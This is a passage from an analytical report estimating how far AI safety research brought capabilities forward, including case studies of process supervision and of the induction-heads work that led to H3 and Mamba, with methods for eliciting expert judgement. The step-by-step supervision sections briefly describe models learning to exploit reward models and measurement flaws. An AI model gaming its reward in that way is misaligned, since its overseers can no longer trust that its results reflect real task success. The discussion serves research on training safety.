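Without *Constitutional AI*, another group would probably have shown within three to twelve months that AI feedback works for training assistants. Three months is plausible because the components already existed and several companies had suitable models. A delay of more than a year is unlikely, given that human labelling was expensive and laborious and AI graders became common during 2023.

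By this report's estimates, AI feedback made assistants of a given quality available a few days to two months early, compared with 3 to 11 months for preference learning. Models trained on AI feedback gave answers about as good as those of models trained on human feedback, and the money saved would have paid for only a few days of progress. Faster relabelling might have saved a company up to nine weeks on one model. The written principles probably added almost nothing to the speedup in 2022 and 2023, when they were mostly about harm.

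The largest uncertainty is about rubrics, which may have improved the models of 2025 and 2026 much more than AI feedback improved those of 2023. But *Constitutional AI* deserves credit for an early start on rubrics only if, without it, other researchers would have gone more than two years without using a model's grades as a reward. That is hard to believe, because many of them were already using models to grade their chatbots.

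## Two comparison cases: step-by-step supervision and interpretability

Preference learning, scaling laws and constitutional training are famous largely because companies adopted them, so judging safety research by these techniques alone is likely to overstate its average effect on capabilities. Suppose safety researchers publish 100 techniques, of which one brings capabilities forward by six months, four by a week each and the rest not at all. The average effect is about two days. Someone who studied only the six-month technique, because it became famous, would overstate the average by a factor of nearly 90.

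The opposite mistake is also possible. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, an April 2023 post by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, argues that a few findings have most of the impact, so five harmless minor publications are little evidence that a major one will be harmless. In the example above, 95 of the techniques do nothing, but one accounts for 26 of the 30 weeks.

Two less well-known lines of safety work give a better idea of how much the effect on capabilities varies. Step-by-step supervision made AI better at choosing correct solutions to mathematics problems, but a leading developer that tried it in training gave it up. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, helped inspire a new network design that the interpretability researchers had not set out to build. People noticed both cases partly because they seemed to affect capabilities, so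 typical safety research has probably had less effect than either.

### Grading each step

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines two kinds of reward model for mathematics. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that a solution's final answer is correct, while a process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct.

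Suppose a model is asked to solve x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. It correctly writes 5x = 2(3x − 7), but then writes 5x = 6x − 7 and concludes that x is 7. An outcome label records only that 7 is wrong, while a process label marks the second line, where the model didn't double the 7.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI compared rewarding a model's reasoning steps with rewarding only its final results. They wanted more reliable reasoning, and they also gave safety reasons for supervising the steps. They argued that rewarding steps people endorse should keep a model's reasoning readable, while rewarding only results could teach it to exploit flaws in how developers measure success.

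In April 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun had already argued for supervising process instead of outcomes, and later that year Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested both methods on primary-school mathematics. The two methods produced similar error rates in final answers, but process supervision needed less data. Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels.

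The labellers read solutions written by a version of GPT-4 and marked each step as correct, wrong or ambiguous, usually stopping at the first mistake. The training set had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To avoid wasting the labellers' time on obvious errors, the team mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly. In a smaller experiment, this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

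The process reward model scores a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Five steps at 95% give a score of 0.77. If one of them drops to 20%, the score falls to 0.16, so a single doubtful step is enough to give a long solution a low score.

The researchers then had a model write up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and let the reward model pick one. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. They also tried recent exams that the underlying model could not have seen in training, with 100 solutions to each problem:

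| Exam | Problems | Most common answer | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the comparison is imperfect. In a fairer test, the team trained much smaller models on identical solutions, using labels from the large process reward model instead of from humans. Process supervision still performed better at every amount of data.

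Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. They hoped this would encourage developers to adopt process supervision, but didn't know whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

The evidence for better performance is good, but it covers only choosing among finished solutions. The team did not use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. Generating 100 solutions also takes about 100 times as much compute as generating one, which is impractical for most products. The safety claim rested on argument, because the experiments did not test whether either method made a model behave more safely.

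### What developers used instead

DeepSeek did try training a model on the scores, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive at scale. Third, the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more compute and complicates the process.

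DeepSeek did find that process reward models were good at picking the best of several answers, which agrees with OpenAI's result. It also cautioned that its failure did not prove the approach could never work.

DeepSeek relied on reinforcement learning on checkable answers to train R1's reasoning. In an experimental version, this raised the score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. The OpenAI team had considered this kind of training less safe because it rewards the result and ignores the reasoning. The experimental version's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, even though this made the model slightly worse at its tasks. This method was much simpler than grading every step. Alibaba also used checkable answers to train Qwen3 to reason, and in 2026 DeepSeek turned to rubrics for tasks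 without such answers.

Researchers have kept working on process reward models, mainly to make the labels cheaper. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common method in which a model completes a solution many times from a given step. If eight of ten attempts reach the right answer, the step scores 0.8. But this method rewards steps for leading to the right answer, whether or not a person would endorse them, so part of the original safety argument no longer applies.

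Process reward models also had trouble with harder problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing ones usually failed to generalise beyond two standard sets of mathematics problems and did worse than language models asked to criticise each step. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), by August 2026 researchers had extended process reward models to AI agents and begun training the reward models with formal verification tools instead of human labels. The paper still describes these models as easy to exploit and proposes checking steps with ordinary programs.

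Step-by-step supervision probably brought capabilities forward by a few days at most, and possibly not at all. The method had been public for over a year and a half when DeepSeek reported getting better results without it. OpenAI may have benefited more, but it has published little about how it trained its reasoning models. The paper's most widely used product may be its test set of 500 problems, which developers adopted as a standard benchmark called MATH-500. DeepSeek's R1 scored 97.3% on it.

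### Heads that continue a pattern

Interpretability could affect capabilities less directly, by helping other researchers understand what makes a good network work. Anthropic's researchers studied it for a safety reason, hoping that understanding a model's internal structures would help them address its current problems and anticipate those of more powerful models.

An attention head is a part of a Transformer that compares the current word with earlier ones and brings forward information from those that match. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "sat" next.

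This takes two heads in different layers. The first adds a record of the previous word to each word, so "sat" carries a record of "cat". The second, the induction head, looks for records that match the current word. When the current word is "cat", it finds "sat" and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. This also works on random sequences, which shows that the model hasn't simply memorised common phrases.

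Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, the ability of a model such as GPT-3 to use earlier text to predict what comes next. They examined 34 Transformers and found that induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning suddenly improved. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but for large models they had only correlational evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, adds that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but works on the same basic principle.

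### From induction heads to H3

A Transformer compares every word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A state space model avoids this by keeping a running summary of fixed size, called the state. For each new input u, it updates the state x and calculates an output y:

xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ

yᵢ = Cxᵢ + Duᵢ

The model learns the matrices A, B, C and D in training. The computation required grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. These models did well on audio but were worse than Transformers at language.

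Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used Anthropic's work to investigate why. They tested small models on two artificial tasks. In the induction task, the model has to recall what followed a special symbol earlier in the sequence. In the associative recall task, it sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by "a", and has to answer "2". Transformers solved both tasks perfectly, while the existing state space models did badly on the first and made many errors on the second.

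The team designed a new layer, H3, for these tasks. One part of it stores the most recent inputs, and a second part can hold information for the rest of the sequence. When the first part detects that the previous symbol was "a", the layer stores the "2" in the second part. When "a" appears again, the layer outputs the "2".

The researchers then trained larger models on web text and measured perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better. They also tried hybrids, in which two of the 12 layers used ordinary attention.

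| Design | Score on the induction task | Perplexity on its own | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D, an earlier state space model | 35.6% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces, another earlier one | 6.8% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 20.6 | – |

On its own, H3 was much better than the earlier designs. But adding two layers of ordinary attention made up for nearly all the weaknesses of one earlier design, Gated State Spaces, which had almost completely failed the induction task. That hybrid also beat the Transformer and came within 0.2 of the H3 hybrid.

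OpenAI's 2020 scaling law for compute gives a rough estimate of how much extra compute would produce the same improvements. Going from 24.0 to 21.0 would take about 2.4 times the compute, or four months of growth if compute grows 11.6-fold a year. Going from 19.8 to 19.6 would take 7% more compute, or about ten days of growth. The ten-day figure is the better estimate of the gain, since a developer without H3 could have built the other hybrid. A gap this small could also be due to chance, and the models had only about 125 million parameters.

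A 1.3-billion-parameter H3 hybrid also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar Transformer. The speedup came mainly from replacing attention with layers that keep a fixed-size state. Other state space hybrids do this too, so the speedup had little to do with induction heads.

Fu and colleagues could have used a similar test without Anthropic's research, since they credit associative recall to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba and colleagues. The work on induction heads gave them reason to believe that success on such a simple task would carry over to real language.

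### From H3 to the hybrids of 2026

H3 had two well-known successors. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), from the same Stanford laboratory, kept H3's overall design but replaced its main state space layer with another kind of filter. Mamba was more influential. Tri Dao developed it with Albert Gu after working on H3.

Earlier state space models updated their summary in the same way for every word. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made the update depend on the word so the model could keep important information and discard the rest. They used the induction task, and another that required copying only certain symbols, to explain why this was needed. Their 3-billion-parameter model matched Transformers twice its size.

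Mamba also had older sources. Gu and Dao named three earlier designs as the closest to their central idea, two of them from 2016 and 2017, before Anthropic existed. They described H3's short-term memory component as a standard local convolution, a common way of combining neighbouring inputs. They also listed other efficient designs, including linear attention from 2020, which, like Mamba, summarises the earlier text in a fixed amount of memory. Without the work on induction heads, researchers would still have had most of the ideas behind Mamba and a strong reason to find ways to process long texts with less computation.

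Many recent models combine full attention with more efficient layers. According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi-K3 keep full attention in a minority of their layers. The other layers use linear methods or window attention, which attends only to a window of recent text and doesn't come from state space models.

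Qwen3.5 is a hybrid built around Gated DeltaNet (*Taylor-Calibrate*, 2026), a form of linear attention that can correct what it has stored instead of only adding to it. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) treats such corrections as one of several ways to improve linear attention, alongside gates that control what the model forgets. Two other hybrid families, Jamba and Nemotron-H, use Mamba layers, so their descent from H3 is clearer.

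Hybrids keep some full attention because purely linear models can lose some of their ability to retrieve information from a long text, as *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) explains. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the full-attention layers retrieve the information, while the linear layers help determine what to look for. H3's designers tried to build retrieval into the linear layers, but developers now rely on full attention for much of it.

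Today's hybrids are therefore unlikely to depend much on the discovery of induction heads. The discovery may have encouraged researchers to test new designs on recall, but they already had such a test. A reasonable estimate is that the discovery brought capabilities forward by zero to ten days. The upper end assumes that the small advantage in the H3 experiment was real and persisted in much larger models.

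### The argument over H3

H3 still worried people in AI safety because it was an actual case of what had been a mostly theoretical concern. Its designers had openly built on safety research to make a more efficient language model. The Hyena team also thanked interpretability researchers. Hobbhahn and Chan reported that two capabilities papers had cited the induction-head work as a core motivation, and the papers' authors confirmed this.

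Sceptics replied that people had credited interpretability with advances before, but none of these had lasted in the best models. One cited the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that general methods using more compute usually beat attempts to build human insight into a system. There are exceptions, including attention itself. But recent hybrids use ordinary attention, which supports the sceptics' view of H3.

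Another participant agreed that interpretability had rarely produced lasting capability gains, but said it had done just as little for alignment. They knew of only one new alignment method that had come from it, which steers a model by adding numbers to its internal activations. Others suggested a few more, including a method for editing facts stored in a model. If interpretability had helped neither capabilities nor alignment much, its small effect on capabilities was not a reason to publish it.

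Counting successes on each side can be misleading, though. According to one reply, another way to make models more capable may add almost nothing if many already exist, while a new way to align them could be very valuable if there are few. A roughly equal number of successes could therefore still favour safety.

The past record may also be a poor guide to the future. One researcher Hobbhahn and Chan consulted thought interpretability had done little for capabilities because it was so primitive. He believed alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that this knowledge could lead to massive gains in capability. A commenter on *should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* quoted an argument that it would be better for capabilities to be six months further ahead after five years if everyone also had good tools for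 looking inside their models.

### Deciding what to publish

In 2023 someone asked Anthropic whether Hyena was a reason to keep more of its interpretability research private. Chris Olah replied that the company did not consider any area of research automatically safe to publish. He said it weighed the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and had a formal review for difficult cases. Olah thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company considered safe, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the reviews are.

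*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* similarly recommends that researchers first share risky findings with a small group they trust. Stephen Casper, another researcher quoted in the post, argued that it may often be better not to do work that is too dangerous to publish.

Even a careful reviewer of the induction heads paper would have had trouble foreseeing in March 2022 that a finding about how Transformers work would help others design a partial replacement for them. If the estimate of zero to ten days is right, withholding the paper would have delayed capabilities very little. It would also have denied other safety researchers a finding that reviews of their field still explain in 2026.

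## What expert judgement can and cannot add

Records show how Google built LaMDA and how often labellers preferred InstructGPT, but not what Google would have done in 2023 if ChatGPT had never existed. Every estimate of acceleration therefore depends partly on judgement. The best-known estimates come from Christiano, Habryka and Ellen, each of whom answered a slightly different question. Researchers in fields such as volcanology and medicine often face similar gaps in their data and sometimes fill them with structured expert elicitation, in which a group of experts give numerical answers to the same carefully worded questions and an analyst combines the answers.

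### What to ask

"How much did RLHF accelerate AI?" would be a poor question for a group of experts, because each might imagine different work not happening. The organisers need to specify which work did not happen in the alternative history, from what date, and what the people involved did instead. They also need a milestone with a known date, such as the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so that "three months later" means the same thing to everyone.

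Experts should give a range as well as a best guess, and say how likely the range is to contain the truth. A best guess of three months could come from someone who is sure the answer is between two and four months, or from someone who would not be surprised by two years.

Experts need to estimate size, delay and persistence separately, because they can reach the same overall estimate from different assumptions. Suppose two experts both estimate an acceleration of one month. One thinks a rival was a month behind and the whole lead persisted, while the other thinks the rival was a year behind but only a twelfth of the lead persisted. If a document then showed that the rival had been six months behind, the first estimate would rise to six months and the second would fall to two weeks.

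### The IDEA protocol

One established method for gathering expert judgement is IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use it when planning trials for rare diseases, where there are few patients to learn from. Each expert first studies the questions and answers them alone. The experts then compare answers and discuss their reasons with the help of a facilitator. Each expert then privately makes a second estimate, and an analyst combines these mathematically, so the experts don't have to reach a consensus.

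For each quantity, the experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, their best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Suppose an expert thinks a rival would have needed 3 to 12 months, most likely 6, and is 60% confident in that range. To compare it with other experts' ranges, the analyst can stretch it to 80% confidence by multiplying each limit's distance from the best estimate by 80/60, which gives a range of 2 to 14 months.

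Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method on 76 people who predicted 14 measurements from the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperatures and turtle strandings. The pooled answers of randomly chosen groups were almost always more accurate than those of individuals. Discussion improved the answers further, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording. Hemming and colleagues also cite evidence from many fields that experience, qualifications and peer recommendations are poor guides to who will judge well, which is a reason not to ask only the most famous researchers about the history of AI.

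*Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports a use of IDEA that is closer to judging AI research: it has helped people predict accurately which scientific findings will replicate. Researchers could eventually check those predictions by repeating the experiments, but they can't rerun 2022 without preference learning to check an estimate of its effect on capabilities.

### Weighting experts by their record

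Organisers can also give more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. The best-known method is Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which Calleo (2026) explains in detail in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. Experts answer seed questions whose answers only the analyst knows. For each question, they give a median, a lower limit that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and an upper limit that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall in these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

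If p stands for these expected shares, s for the actual shares and N for the number of seed questions, the analyst calculates

T = 2N × the sum of s × ln(s ÷ p) over the four intervals.

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. Suppose there are 20 seed questions, and the truth falls in one expert's four intervals 1, 10, 8 and 1 times. T is then 0.22 and the score is 0.97. If another expert's ranges are too narrow and the counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4, T is 12.4 and the score is 0.006.

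An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times a measure of how informative their ranges are. Experts below a cut-off get no weight. Even if the overconfident expert's ranges were twice as informative as the other expert's, the other expert would still get about 80 times as much weight.

Experts are often overconfident. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) reports on 72 experts who estimated for the World Health Organization how foodborne diseases reach people. Only four had a calibration score above 0.05, and experts who gave narrower ranges tended to be less accurate. Averaging all the experts' answers equally produced well-calibrated but vague results. Weighting the experts by performance made the results more informative and gave a better combined score in 69% of the panels.

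The case for performance weights is weaker than some headline results suggest. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that they beat equal weights in 44 of 45 earlier experiments, but those experiments tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. Aspinall and colleagues, however, cite later tests on fresh questions that also favoured performance weights. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), critics also think ten seed questions are too few to tell whether an expert is well calibrated, and calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

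Another weakness of seed questions about AI is that their answers tend to be correlated. An expert who underestimates the overall pace of AI progress can get ten benchmark questions wrong through that one mistake. Calleo calculates that if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of them carries no more information than about 15 independent ones. In simulations with correlated questions, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%.

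An elicitation about acceleration would therefore need seed questions from different periods and on different subjects. Some could be drawn from companies' unpublished records, such as a question about the month in which a rival first tried a technique, and others from unpublished comparisons of training methods. A good score would justify only some extra trust, because these questions would test how well experts know what happened, not how well they judge what would have happened otherwise.

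### What researchers have been willing to say

No published survey of safety researchers comes close to this standard. In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response, according to its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*.

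Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. One statement was that people should not do alignment research with "some probability of advancing capabilities". Another was that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. Respondents generally disagreed with both, but predicted that their colleagues would see the two kinds of work as incompatible.

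AE Studio interprets this to mean that researchers think capabilities are advancing so fast that alignment research is unlikely to add much. That would imply they believe the acceleration is small, but this interpretation is the company's own inference. The statements concern whether people should do such research, not how much it has accelerated capabilities. Someone could expect a large acceleration and still disagree with the first statement because they think the safety benefit is larger. Others may have disagreed because almost any useful research has *some* probability of advancing capabilities. The respondents cared about speed, since more than 60% supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. Two complained that the questions about capabilities were unclear.

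One reader who quit the survey halfway suspected that the respondents were mostly junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. The sample therefore seems reasonable for learning about attitudes, but even with a perfect sample, these answers could not be used to estimate how many months safety-motivated techniques accelerated capabilities.

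Researchers wrongly predicted what their colleagues believe, and such mistakes may lead them to adjust their own answers towards a consensus that doesn't exist. This is a good reason for future surveys to collect private estimates before any discussion.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked them when human-level AI would arrive, how likely a catastrophe was, whether their favoured research could backfire, and what mistakes the field had made. He did not ask how much safety research had accelerated AI.

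When discussing mistakes, five respondents thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed. All three were founded partly out of concern about safety. One of the five, Daniel Filan, asked what we would think if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Another respondent, Jamie Bernardi, thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT got policymakers interested in AI.

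McLean warns that the other 12 did not necessarily disagree with the five, since not every topic came up in every interview. The five were also judging whole companies, so their views are weak evidence about any particular technique. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers had withheld results for fear of helping AI developers, so the sample may have lacked people who expected safety research to accelerate capabilities a lot.

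More recent projects do ask for numbers, but about the future. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the panel's average expert gave a 23% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030. One reader argued that the organisers had misreported the answers to that question, so even a well-funded panel can have trouble with wording. No elicitation from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked experts how many months earlier AI arrived because of safety research.

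### How well do experts judge the pace of AI?

Forecasts offer an indirect test of expert judgement, because people can check them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public underestimated progress most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

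Some of the errors were large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054, but AI solved one in 2026. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

Experts don't always err in this direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

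An expert who underestimates how fast AI is progressing will tend to overestimate how much a technique accelerated it. Suppose an expert correctly judges that a technique had a compute-equivalent gain of 5, but thinks effective compute grows only fivefold a year. The expert would estimate a lead of 12 months, but if effective compute grows 11.6-fold a year, the lead is about 8 months. The same expert might also overestimate how long rivals would have needed to catch up. It is therefore better to ask experts for the gain as a factor and let the analyst convert it into time.

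Todd blames some of his errors on assuming that progress is linear. A rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Asking experts for ratios should help correct this error too.

### Stakes, hindsight and shared friends

Jiang and colleagues recommend experts who have no part in the trial they are helping to plan. That is hard to follow here because the people who know the history best took part in it. They have reasons to overestimate the effect, to make their work look important, or to underestimate it, to avoid blame for speeding up AI. Some also own shares in AI companies, and three of McLean's respondents worried that researchers at these companies have conflicts of interest. Contracts can also limit what current and former employees may say.

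Critics also have a stake. Someone who has campaigned against AI companies has a stronger case if safety researchers gave those companies a lead of several years. But a stake doesn't always make people inaccurate. Company leaders have the most to gain from optimistic forecasts, yet theirs were more accurate than most in Todd's review. A sensible compromise is to let both groups present evidence and make estimates, but report their estimates separately from those of outsiders, such as economists who study innovation.

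Hindsight bias affects outsiders too. Now that chatbots have proved to be worth billions of dollars, outsiders can easily assume that a rival would soon have trained one on human preferences, and forget how many researchers had doubted the method. Before making their estimates, experts could reduce this bias by reading what people wrote at the time, but they would still know how things turned out.

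Shared social circles make it less useful to ask more people. Four of McLean's respondents thought many people in AI safety rely too much on the views of a few leaders. If n experts are equally accurate and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.3, 17 people count as 2.9 independent experts and 125 people count as 3.3. A few economists or engineers from outside the field would add more than another hundred readers of the same forum.

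### Four questions about preference learning

A better survey could start by describing one alternative history. From January 2017 to December 2022, nobody at OpenAI or DeepMind works on learning from human preferences. The people who did so work on other machine learning problems at the same companies, and everyone else is free to react. Experts would then answer four questions, giving two limits, a best estimate and a confidence level for each:

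1. **Size.** A developer in early 2022 has GPT-3 and as much money and staff time as OpenAI spent on InstructGPT, but uses only supervised fine-tuning. By what factor would the model's pretraining compute have to grow before labellers preferred its answers to InstructGPT's half the time? If no amount would be enough, say so.
2. **Delay.** In the alternative history, how many months after March 2022 would any developer first have had preference learning, or a method that worked about as well on a model of the same size?
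3. **Persistence.** Suppose instead that slower progress in fine-tuning had delayed the first chatbot as good as ChatGPT by six months, to the end of May 2023. How many months later than September 2026 would a model first have scored 94% on FrontierMath?
4. **Total.** In the alternative history, how many months later than September 2026 would a model first have reached that score?

Researchers could partly check the answers about size by fine-tuning older models in both ways. The other three questions have no such test, but an expert's answers should at least be consistent. Suppose an expert gives a gain of 4, a delay of 12 months and, for the question about persistence, one month out of six. A gain of 4 is worth about seven months of growth, which is shorter than the delay, so the lead is seven months. A sixth of that lead persists, so the total should be slightly over one month. If the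 expert gave a total of a year, the facilitator can point out the conflict during the discussion and ask which answer to change.

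## Does an early lead bring later milestones forward?

By 2024, Meta was training its models with a simpler form of preference learning, so OpenAI's early start no longer gave it an advantage over Meta. If later milestones still arrive sooner, the cause must be something that began during the lead and outlasted it.

Investment is the most obvious way an early lead could bring later milestones forward. Suppose a chatbot's popularity leads a company to order a data centre six months earlier than it otherwise would have. The company still gets the data centre early, even if every competitor has caught up on fine-tuning by then. The effect also outlasts the lead when students move into AI, or investors fund start-ups, because of the chatbot. But these effects can fade too. If chip factories are already running at full capacity, an early order mostly changes who gets the chips, and some of the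 students would have moved into AI a year later anyway.

### A simple model

The following formula is this report's own simplification:

lasting shift = persistence × the smaller of the lead and the replacement delay.

Suppose a technique provides a compute-equivalent gain of 5, which is worth 8 months of ordinary growth, but rivals would have had a substitute after 6 months. Then only 6 of the 8 months count. If a tenth of that advantage persists, later milestones come 0.6 months early, or about two and a half weeks.

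| Lead | Replacement delay | Persistence | Lasting shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6 months | 0.1 | 2.6 weeks |
| 16 months | 6 months | 0.1 | 2.6 weeks |
| 3 months | 6 months | 0.1 | 1.3 weeks |
| 8 months | 3 months | 0.1 | 1.3 weeks |
| 8 months | 24 months | 0.1 | 3.5 weeks |
| 8 months | 6 months | 0.01 | 2 days |
| 8 months | 6 months | 0.5 | 13 weeks |

Doubling the lead does not change the result here, and quadrupling the delay adds less than a week. Persistence matters far more because nobody knows its value to within a factor of ten.

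The estimates for preference learning in earlier sections imply a persistence of about 4%. They put good assistants 3 to 11 months early and much more advanced AI two days to three weeks early, with midpoints on a logarithmic scale of 5.7 months and 6.5 days. Combining the extremes gives a persistence of anywhere from 0.6% to 23%. The estimate for more advanced AI counted only the effects of ChatGPT's success, so any other lasting effect would raise these percentages.

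The formula assumes that doubling a lead doubles its lasting effect, but some reactions are all or nothing. Google declared its "code red" once, and a shorter lead might have triggered it too. The formula also leaves out that persistence probably differs between milestones, because a data centre that opens six months early matters more for the next model than for one ten years later. Persistence could even be negative. One participant in the argument over ChatGPT suggested that sudden breakthroughs would increase public support for regulation, and that Google and Microsoft might welcome rules that smaller competitors could not afford.

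The most important omission may be AI's own contribution to research. If a technique makes AI research 10% faster during a six-month lead, the field gains 0.6 months of progress and keeps it after rivals catch up, which alone gives a persistence of 0.1. Chatbots did little AI research in 2022, so this effect was probably small for preference learning, but it could be much larger for a technique discovered now.

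METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied this effect in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the finding rules out the strongest claims that a compute shortage would cancel the benefit of extra research labour. But he thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later, in which case less of an early lead would persist.

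### Can a small lead grow?

Some critics of Christiano think a small early lead can grow into a large one because progress compounds. In 2023, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment. If that money grows by 20% a year, it becomes $12.4 billion after ten years.

The sum is right, but the time gained stays the same. Suppose total investment starts at $100 billion and also grows by 20% a year. The extra money is 2% of the total both at the start and ten years later, which equals a little under six weeks of growth each time.

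A member of DeepMind's alignment team made the same point with an equation. If capability C grows in proportion to its current level, then dC/dt = kC, and pushing C to where it would have been a month later brings every future milestone forward by exactly one month. Persistence is then 1, and it would be lower if someone else would have supplied a substitute. Conjecture had drawn a graph in which a "small" early increase in capability brought catastrophe much closer, but that increase was equivalent to between a third and half of the time remaining.

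Other people expect even a very long head start to shrink. In another discussion, one participant considered the possibility that people worried about AI had started the race to build it ten years early by helping to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He expected a world without that head start to reach human-level AI less than four years after ours, which is a persistence below 0.4. He reasoned that video games would have kept improving graphics chips, so latecomers could have used much better hardware to make the easy discoveries quickly. He thought the delay could be longer only if much of the progress depended on insights that had to come one after another. Another participant guessed that the speedup was about five years.

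### The overhang argument

Christiano thinks holding back a useful technique can make later progress faster and more abrupt. Without RLHF, he argues, people would have underestimated language models for longer, so progress would have been slower at first and then faster once they realised what the models could do. Similarly, he argues that if companies put off large training runs, they can later increase their spending more quickly because they start from smaller budgets. He would rather the first AI capable of transforming the world cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, presumably because that would leave less room for a sudden jump.

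In early 2023 he suggested that making AI look a year better now might bring advanced AI forward by half a year, a persistence of 0.5, because chips, investment and the training of new researchers also take time. He expected lower persistence for RLHF in particular, because developers could add it quickly once they wanted it.

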